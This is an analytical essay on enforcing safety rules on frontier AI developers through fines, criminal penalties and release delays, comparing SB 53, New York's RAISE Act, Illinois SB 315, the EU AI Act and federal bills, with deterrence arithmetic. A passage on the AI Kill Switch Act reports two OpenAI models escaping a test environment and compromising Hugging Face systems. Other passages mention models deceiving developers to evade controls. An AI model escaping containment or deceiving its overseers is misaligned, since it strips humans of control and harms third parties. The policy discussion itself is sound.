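# Fines, criminal penalties and release delays as ways to enforce rules on AI developers

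## What fines, prosecutions and release delays are meant to do

Governments can use fines, criminal penalties and release delays to enforce safety rules on the companies that train the most capable AI models. A fine takes money from a company that has broken a rule. A criminal penalty requires a conviction and can apply to the company or the people who run it. A release delay keeps a finished model from some or all outside users for a time. Drug regulators, bank supervisors and aviation authorities have used versions of all three for decades. The AI industry is unusual in how fast it changes. A company's revenue can multiply within a year, and a new model may be the best available for only a few weeks.

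### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. That description is too loose for a court, so each law sets numerical thresholds. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law can therefore apply before the company has finished any model. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties.

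Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that about five to eight companies qualify under SB 53. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) count five to ten American firms at the frontier and estimate that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that computing power is a good marker. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to the computing time it spent on each answer. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold, yet could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather the law define which companies it covers than which models, for instance by annual spending on AI research or computing. This suits fines, which are imposed on companies, and a company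 could not escape the law by training a smaller model. A release delay applies to a particular model, so a government that wants both sanctions will probably need both kinds of definition. Either definition would leave out some smaller companies, and California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that their models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### From training to release

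Training produces a model's weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Before release, nobody outside the company has access to the model unless someone steals it, so a rule can only concern how the developer works: how it guards the weights, what tests it runs, and what it tells the state. Breaking any such rule can lead to a fine or prosecution.

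Internal use comes next, and often starts well before any customer sees the model. The developer's own staff test it and use it for research and programming. SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to have a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and to send summaries of its assessments of that risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. A developer that fails to send them can face a civil penalty even if it never releases the model. A release delay does nothing at this stage, because the company can still use a model that the government keeps from customers. If the danger lies in internal use, a government needs an order that restricts the use itself.

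Many developers then give access to selected outsiders before, or instead of, the general public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this on 9 November 2026 with two variants of one underlying model. It released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research. A release delay can work the same way, keeping a model from the public while hospitals or security teams use it. Such access may still count as deployment under SB 53, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A laboratory that tests Mythos for Anthropic is therefore outside the definition, while a biomedical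 institute that uses Mythos for its own research seems to be inside it.

General release is the natural point for a delay. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, which gives the state a fixed date to work with, although publishing a report is a much lighter duty than obtaining permission. A government can also impose a delay after release by ordering a suspension. This is technically simple if the developer runs the model on servers it controls, but it is more disruptive than a delay before release because customers have by then built products on the model.

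Some developers publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two Chinese models from 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, among those with open weights. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. A government can fine the developer afterwards, but only a delay before publication keeps the model out of circulation.

### The sanctions and their neighbours

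A civil or administrative fine is money a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. A court or regulator imposes it without a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty (a fine, imprisonment or another sentence) requires a conviction, and usually proof of a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge that a statement was false.

A release delay is not always a punishment. A developer may hold a model back by its own choice, or because a government asked or ordered it to. An authority with the right powers could order a delay because tests are unfinished, without alleging that anyone broke a rule. Unlike a fine or prosecution, which responds to a breach, a delay can be based on a forecast of what the model might do. Any dispute is then about evidence of danger, which can be harder to settle than whether a company filed a report on time.

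Unlike fines, damages compensate victims, and a court measures them by the harm. A developer can be fined for missing a report even if nobody was hurt, but damages require harm, so a claim for them can come late. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill of 2024, would have let the attorney general seek damages for "critical harms" (mass casualties or losses above $500 million) caused by a developer's failure to meet its duties.

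An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, with further penalties for disobedience. A court can use one to delay a model's release, and a government can achieve the same effect through licensing, a regulator's order or informal pressure.

A law can attach a penalty to breaking a voluntary pledge. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks by choice. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with such a framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. Because each developer still writes most of the rules that the state will enforce against it, it has a reason to promise little. The statute only partly limits this by listing ten subjects that every framework must address.

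### Deterring, preventing and condemning

Deterrence means preventing a breach by making the expected penalty larger than the expected gain. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that the state imposes it. A fine works only through deterrence, so executives have to know the rule, believe that the state may catch them, and care more about the loss than about shipping the model. If they miscalculate, or if they think that coming second would ruin the company anyway, the fine does not prevent the risky act.

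A fine can also fail to deter because the company cannot pay it. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets are worth less than the harm it might cause, so no fine can fully deter it. The leading developers are rich enough that this matters only for extreme harms. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including options and similar securities, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause $1 billion of property damage in a single incident, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic could pay for an accident at the bottom of that range. An engineered pandemic might cost more than the company is worth, and threatening a fine above that amount would not deter it further. A small start-up would reach that limit at a much lower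 level of harm.

A release delay can physically prevent harm without persuading the developer that safety is in its interest. Outside users cannot get help building a weapon from a model they cannot access. A delay still needs some deterrence, because the company has to obey the order. But the threat of punishment is far more credible than it is for skipping a safety test, because a public launch is hard to hide and a skipped test may stay hidden for years. A delay only blocks outside access to one model. It does not restrict the developer's internal use, protect the public if someone steals the weights, or apply to a rival's equally capable model.

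Condemnation is the aim that criminal law serves best, because a conviction is a public finding that someone did wrong. A civil fine expresses less blame, and a company that expects to pay one may come to treat it as a business expense. Whether public blame changes what AI companies do is an empirical question, but some people value it regardless because they think lying to the public about a catastrophic risk deserves blame even if punishment deters nobody. The drawback of prosecution is its heavier burden of proof.

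A measure that serves one of these aims may not serve another. Suppose a developer conceals a test result and releases a dangerous model. A large fine may deter other companies but leave the model online. A suspension takes the model offline, but if the regulator orders it as a precaution, it does not condemn anyone for the concealment.

### What money and time are worth to a developer

The revenue figures in the news are mostly run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a year, rather than audited annual turnover. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Prothom Alo's report on the company's filing. OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters could not verify. OpenAI's measure adds revenue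 from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

Revenue for a completed quarter is a more reliable measure. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, though The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the whole of 2025 at $4.59 billion, about one eighteenth of its run rate ten months later. A penalty set as a percentage of last year's turnover will therefore be very small relative to this year's revenue.

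Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $184 million a day. A release delay would cost it less than that, because the older models stay on sale and the company would lose only the growth that the new model would have brought. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports a $10 billion rise in the run rate within a single month. If a delay pushed back a rise of that size by one month, the company would forgo roughly $830 million. This illustrative figure is probably high, since some of October's growth would have come without any new model. OpenAI's experience suggests that the cost varies a great deal from launch to launch, and that holding back a weak model costs little. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and then stalled, in large part because customers were lukewarm about GPT-6.2.

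A developer has to pay for its computing capacity even when a delay stops it from selling its newest model. NDTV Profit reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $194 million a day, and that nearly all of its commitments are for computing and infrastructure.

A developer's or country's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days from March 2023. From then until June 2026, seventeen other models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

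A company can stay ahead of its rivals for much longer than seven weeks, because that median measures how long each model leads, and a company can overtake its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 overtook it and led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, by half a point, which is well within the margin of error.

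The gap between leading developers can also be close to nothing. In Epoch's data for June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has moved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap equals about a week of progress. A two-month delay imposed on only one company would set it back more than two points relative to the other, while the same delay imposed on both would leave their order unchanged.

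The gap is wider between countries. In Epoch AI's comparison, every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, still scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. A sanction or delay that one country imposes alone may therefore be tolerable for some weeks, but much less so for a year.

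A month's delay can hurt a developer in this position as much as a fine of several hundred million dollars. Unlike a fixed fine, a delay costs more as the business grows. But the harm has little to do with how serious the breach was, and part of it falls on customers who did nothing wrong.

The designer of a sanction must first define the forbidden conduct, such as a missing report, a false statement or an unsafe release, because the definition determines what a prosecutor must later prove. The designer can then decide how large the fine should be and how the state will detect breaches and bring cases. The next questions are whether fines have changed what companies do and, where fines are not enough, when to prosecute the company or its executives. For release delays, the designer must work out who has the legal power to hold back a model, whether a delay would reduce the danger, and how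 long it should last. The last decision is whether to act alone or wait for other countries.

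## Choosing what to fine: the penalties in force and proposed

Most of the fines that legislators have written for frontier developers punish a failure to publish, report or keep a promise, and none requires proof that a model hurt anyone. The European Union and three American states have enacted such fines, and several bills in Congress would add federal ones. The amounts range from $1,000 a day to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

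### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a separate penalty clause for companies that make general-purpose models. *Article 101*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, allows the European Commission to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it sets the maximum fine for a leading developer.

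To fine a provider, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of four things: infringed the Act's relevant provisions, withheld information or supplied it in misleading form, failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested, or failed to give access to a model for evaluation. The Commission sets the fine itself, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and hearing the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

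Article 99, the Act's general penalty clause, leaves member states to write penalties into national law. It mostly concerns companies that sell or use AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Its maximum fine is higher. As adopted in 2024, it allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million for practices that the Act bans. A frontier developer can fall under both articles if it also sells products built on its model.

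### Three American states

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a safety incident, or fails to comply with its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but this section sets no fine for them if they don't.

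An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million. Legislators cut it to $1 million as one of several changes to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). They also dropped independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

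New York cut its fines by the same proportion. The original clause of its RAISE Act, in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the Attorney General seek an injunction. The amended clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), lowers these limits to $1 million and $3 million and provides only for fines. It has the same four triggers as California's clause and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

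Illinois adopted the same penalty amounts as New York when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also penalizes a fifth violation, failing to have an independent auditor check compliance each year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires such audits. The state's emergency management agency can separately charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

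The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but some duties, including those to write a framework, comply with it and hire an auditor, do not start until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois therefore cannot fine a developer for breaking its own framework before then. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. At the signing, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

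### Bills in Congress

The broadest federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026. It has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

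The lowest tier has no revenue test. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). That draft would have placed no duties on a start-up with billions from investors but no sales, even if it trained a frontier model. The July text would require such a start-up to report incidents, but not to write a framework until its revenue reached $50 million.

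Breaching most of these duties could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and every day would count as a new violation. Operating without registration would carry a separate penalty of $10,000 a day. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders against a dangerous model. Disobeying an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a criminal offence. The US Attorney General would bring the cases. State attorneys general who opt into the reporting system could sue over the ordinary duties, but a federal suit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

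The FRONTIER Act would bar states from enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, so it would probably displace much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. Companies could face a larger maximum fine but would have fewer enforcers and a single set of rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to be able to stop its system, cut off users and shut the system down, and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could fine the company up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. The department would set these fines itself after a hearing. A company that corrects a trivial or technical violation within 30 days of discovering it would owe nothing.

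Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the bill, H.R. 9917 (PolicyRisk, *HR9917*), on 23 July 2026 (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Lieu was still pressing Congress to pass it two weeks later (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not deploy a model or release it as open source. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the bill would apply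 above a threshold of 10^26 operations, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026 would require companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A company that refused would owe at least $100,000 a day while the model stayed available. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* adds that the Attorney General would first have to give the company seven days to comply. Another bill, from Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, reportedly carries a penalty of $250,000 per violation per day, but that figure is unconfirmed.

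| Law or bill | Who can face the fine | What triggers it | Amount | Who imposes it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Breach of the Act's model rules; withholding information, access or a requested measure | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Court, in a suit by the state Attorney General | In force since January 2026 |
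| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same four as California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Court, in a suit by the state Attorney General | Effective 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same four, plus a missing audit; separately, a missing disclosure statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for the statement | Court, in a suit by the state Attorney General; state agency for the daily penalty | Effective 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |
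| FRONTIER Act | All frontier developers, with more duties for larger ones | Breach of transparency, framework, reporting or verification duties; disobeying an emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for emergency orders; $10,000 a day for non-registration | Court, in a suit by the US Attorney General or, for ordinary duties, a participating state | Proposed July 2026 |
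| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million from systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | No shutdown capability; unreported incidents; disobeying an emergency order | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million a day for emergency orders | Department of Homeland Security | Proposed July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Refusing federal evaluation; deploying without compliance | At least $1 million a day | Federal government | Proposed 2025 |
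| Secure A.I. Development Act | Providers of frontier models | Refusing the NSA access before release | At least $100,000 a day | Federal government, after notice from the Attorney General | Proposed 2026 |

### Paperwork, unsafe conduct or harm

Fines for missing paperwork are simple to apply because regulators only have to check whether a report was filed by the deadline. Regulators also need these reports to do anything else. But a company can file every document on time and still release a dangerous model, so a law that fines only missing paperwork mostly helps regulators get information.

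A fine for unsafe conduct targets the danger more directly, but someone has to decide what counts as unsafe. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Commission has to judge whether a provider did enough. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids much of this difficulty by imposing one specific duty, to be able to shut a system down. An inspector could test this by asking a company to shut down its system in a drill, although passing would show little about how the model behaves the rest of the time.

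The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it lists no fine for falling short of that standard. The licensed organisation reports any shortfall and recommends corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about them. The bill lists fines for refusing to hire the organisation, denying it access, failing to respond or misrepresenting the response. A developer that responded to every report but fixed very little might owe nothing, unless later regulations made the corrections compulsory or the danger was imminent enough for an emergency order.

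A fine for harm would be the easiest to explain to the public. But like a claim for damages, it would come late, and the state would have to show that the model caused the harm. New York's clause preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. Harm can still affect the size of a fine, because all three state laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation. A court could reasonably impose a larger fine for hiding a fatal accident than for leaving a supported language out of a transparency report.

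### When the developer writes its own rules

Suppose two large developers publish safety frameworks in California. The first promises that outside experts will test every new model for six weeks before release, and the second promises to use outside experts where appropriate. Both then test a model for two weeks and release it. The first developer has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second has probably complied, even though the two models are equally well tested. The first developer would have good reason to use vaguer wording next year.

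SB 53's list of required subjects does little to stop this, because the bill sets no particular standards for what developers write, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledges. A developer can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On one reading of that rule, it could drop the six-week test on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the revised framework and justification nearly a month later.

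The reply is that publication exposes weak frameworks. Customers, journalists, employees and legislators can compare the two documents and ask why one company promises so much less. A company that drops a commitment has to justify the change in public, which may hurt it more than a $1 million fine would. Because false statements are banned, the second developer also cannot advertise six weeks of testing that it does not do.

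I would expect this pressure to work better against a retreat than against a framework that was vague from the beginning.

A company that never promised six weeks of testing has no change to justify, and readers may not notice that the promise is missing. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

Audits make the problem worse unless someone also sets a minimum standard. An Illinois auditor will check whether a developer followed its own framework, which raises the first company's risk of a fine but not the second's. The FRONTIER Act would address this by giving the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which it would review every year. Officials would have to write good requirements for a technology that changes within months, and a poor minimum could become the standard everyone aims for.

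The EU's approach weakens the incentive in another way. A provider must meet the AI Act's duties whatever it has promised. When the Commission sets a fine under Article 101, it must also take into account commitments the provider made under a code of practice, but the article does not specify whether these should raise or lower the fine. If the Commission treats them as a reason for leniency, providers will have a reason to make them.

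### Counting by violation, day or turnover

Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report 60 days late. California's clause has no daily multiplier, so this is probably one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be 60 violations, with a maximum of $60 million. The EU cap is based on turnover, so the delay would not change it. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit is €300 million for any infringement, and the Commission considers duration when it sets a fine within that limit.

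Setting penalties per violation leaves room to argue about what counts as one violation. A report with five false statements could be one violation or five, and the difference matters more in New York and Illinois, where the maximum penalty triples after the first violation.

Daily penalties suit failures that a company can still correct, such as a missing report or a refusal to give access, because each day of delay increases the fine. They fit a single act less well. If a developer publishes a model's weights without running a test that its framework required, the FRONTIER Act does not settle whether the breach lasts one day or continues until someone runs the test.

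Daily penalties can also discourage developers from admitting violations. A developer that has hidden a reportable incident for 300 days could face up to $300 million if it comes forward, and possibly nothing if it stays silent. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring the department to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets the penalty.

The two Senate bills with known amounts set minimum penalties, while the other laws and bills mostly set maximums. A minimum prevents a token fine, but it forces the government to choose between a heavy penalty and none when the breach is small. Warner's seven-day notice period reduces this problem, since a company that made an honest mistake could correct it before any fine began.

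### Internal use or only released models

Illinois follows SB 53 in requiring summaries of the risks from internal use. The FRONTIER Act goes further by applying its outside assessments and emergency orders to internal use. Warner's fine, by contrast, applies only while a model is available without the guidance from NSA testing.

The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer their technology to third parties, and its revenue test counts money earned from that technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this could leave out a newly launched model. The department could update the definitions by rule, which may be the simplest way to close the gap.

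The bill's treatment of testing is a more serious problem. Rep. Ted Lieu's office links the bill to OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had escaped a testing environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet the bill excludes incidents that happen within "red-teaming or other structured testing", so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that the exclusion applies. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model that has reached the internet has left that environment. The bill would be clearer if it stated that the exclusion ends when a model escapes.

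California and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act differ on when a developer must report losing control of a model. In California, loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, any loss of control would count, and the developer would have to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened. A developer that didn't report a harmless escape might break no rule in California but could owe up to $1 million a day under the federal bill.

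## Setting the size of a fine

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) analyzes this as an economic problem, assuming that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. This assumption is debatable for burglars but fits companies with finance departments better, with some exceptions that are important for AI.

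### The deterrence condition

Let G be the company's gain from a breach, F the fine, and p the probability that the state detects the breach and imposes the fine. A company that cares only about average outcomes will obey if pF is greater than G. The fine must therefore exceed G/p, so halving p doubles the necessary fine.

In an invented example, skipping a required test lets a developer ship a model 30 days early, which is worth $500 million to it, and the state has a 20% chance of catching and fining it. The fine has to exceed $2.5 billion to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. A state that caps fines at $1 million per violation would have to prove 2,500 violations to reach that amount. A fine of 3% on turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, but with a 20% chance of paying it, the expected penalty is only $120 million. The developer would ship early and gain $380 million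 on average.

A company also pays a fine some time after the breach, and the delay makes the fine less costly. If the company discounts future payments at an annual rate r and pays T years after the breach, F has to exceed G(1 + r)^T divided by p. With a three-year delay and a 10% discount rate, the $2.5 billion in the example becomes $3.3 billion.

The fine must be larger still if the state makes mistakes about guilt. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *Law, Public Enforcement of*, point out that clearing guilty companies weakens deterrence, and so does fining innocent ones, because a company that may be fined even if it complies has less to gain from complying. If a is the chance of wrongly clearing a company under investigation and c the chance of wrongly fining one, the condition becomes p(1 − a − c)F > G. With a at 25% and c at 5%, the fine in the example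 has to exceed $3.6 billion before discounting for delay, or about $4.75 billion after.

Settlements also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell reason that a company settles because settling costs it less than it expects to lose at trial, so a state that settles most of its cases needs to set higher fines. They also note that deterrence depends on how likely offenders think they are to be caught. A regulator that doubles its inspectors may therefore wait some time before any developer behaves differently.

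### Pricing a breach or forbidding it

A fine can also be based on harm instead of G. In the standard economic theory, the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. The offender then pays, on average, for the harm he does, and breaks the rule only if he gains more than that, in which case the breach should happen under this theory.

A fine based on expected harm can be very different from one based on the developer's gain. Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a safety test, and that skipping it creates a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, the fine should be $500 million, so that the developer expects to pay $100 million on average. That is less than its gain, so it releases the model without the test. If the chance of disaster is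 instead one in 1,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the fine should be $5 billion. The developer then expects to pay more than it gains, so it delays the release. A regulator probably couldn't tell those two probabilities apart for a new model, so the harm-based fine is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

The company's gain is easier to estimate than the harm, because the company will have sales forecasts and launch plans that an investigator can demand. Using the gain also suits frontier AI because the theory counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society, but much of what a developer earns by launching first may be business that a more careful rival would have had. Legislators who want developers to run the tests rather than pay to skip them have to accept that a fine larger than the gain will also stop some breaches that would have done more good than harm.

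### Caps compared with revenue

A company with revenue of $40 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. For a company with revenue of $70 billion a year, a penalty of $20 million a day is about a tenth of daily revenue. The table makes the same comparison using the latest reported run rates of the two largest developers. Run rates are unaudited, so the figures show only roughly how large each penalty is relative to revenue.

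| Maximum penalty | Where it appears | Against OpenAI's $50 billion run rate | Against Anthropic's $81 billion run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million per violation | California; first violation in New York and Illinois | 10.5 minutes of revenue | 6.5 minutes |
| $3 million per violation | Later violations in New York and Illinois | 32 minutes | 19 minutes |
| $1 million a day | FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | 0.7% of daily revenue | 0.5% |
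| $10 million a day | FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | 7% | 4.5% |
| $20 million a day | AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | 15% | 9% |

Revenue measures how much a company would notice a fine, but whether the fine deters a breach depends on what the company gains from it. A developer that files a transparency report late saves a little staff time, so a $1 million fine may be plenty to prevent that. In the invented example, being early is worth about $16.7 million a day. A $1 million fine with a 20% chance of being paid has an expected cost of $200,000, which is what the developer gains in about 17 minutes.

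The AI Act ties its cap on fines to turnover in the preceding financial year, so the cap lags behind a fast-growing company. For a company with steady revenue, 3% of turnover is 11 days' income. By Mint's figures, 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue is $138 million, which is about 15 hours' income at its October 2026 run rate. In general, the cap shrinks relative to a company's current revenue by the same factor that revenue has grown since the year used to set the cap.

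The gap can close when the next year's accounts replace the old ones. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a 3% cap based on 2026 turnover would be at least $990 million. If the law counts the preceding year from the Commission's decision and not from the breach, a slow investigation raises the maximum fine for a growing company and lowers it for one whose revenue has collapsed. Legislators could instead base the cap on the last completed quarter's revenue multiplied by four whenever that gives a higher figure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so the cap would be roughly $2 billion. A quarter's revenue can still mislead, but an auditor can check it, unlike a run rate.

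A low cap also weakens marginal deterrence when the same maximum applies to every breach. Polinsky and Shavell use this term for the effect of punishing worse acts more heavily, which gives someone who is going to offend anyway a reason to choose the lesser offence. California's limit is $1 million both for a missing document and for releasing a model in breach of the developer's own safety framework. A judge can set a smaller fine for the missing document, but a developer that has already missed its filing deadline has very little more to fear from skipping the test as well.

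### Companies that cannot pay

The condition pF > G assumes that the company can pay F. Shavell (1986) argues in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything in either case. His corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

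A company can't pay more than it owns, so the expected penalty is the chance of paying multiplied by the fine or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. A start-up with $1 billion in assets and a 20% chance of paying would lose at most $200 million on average, so no fine will deter it from a breach worth more than that. A low chance of detection can push the necessary fine above the start-up's assets even when the breach wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

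The largest developers are far from that limit for most breaches, but their stock-market value exaggerates what they could pay after a disaster. That value is an estimate of future profits, and a disaster caused by the company's model would probably destroy most of those profits. Secured lenders also collect before accident victims, and a company can put a risky project in a subsidiary that owns little.

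One answer is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for harm. Polinsky and Shavell explain that this helps when assets are limited because the expected harm from an act is smaller than the harm itself, so a smaller sanction is enough. In the earlier example of a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, a penalty that applies only after the disaster would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay in those circumstances. A fine for skipping the test would have to be $1 billion if the state always found out, or $5 billion if it found out one time in five. Anthropic or OpenAI might be able to pay either. The drawback is that someone has to estimate how dangerous the act is, whereas a court can count the losses after a disaster.

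### The prize for winning a race

The gain from a breach is hardest to limit when coming first wins a whole market rather than a month's sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists an existential race for market share among the pressures that distort developers' spending on safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leadership in AI is worth $500 billion and that skipping a test raises a developer's chance of winning it by one percentage point. The breach is then worth $5 billion, and at a 20% chance of detection the fine has to exceed $25 billion to deter it. A developer that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second has even less to fear from a fine, because it would then be unable to pay.

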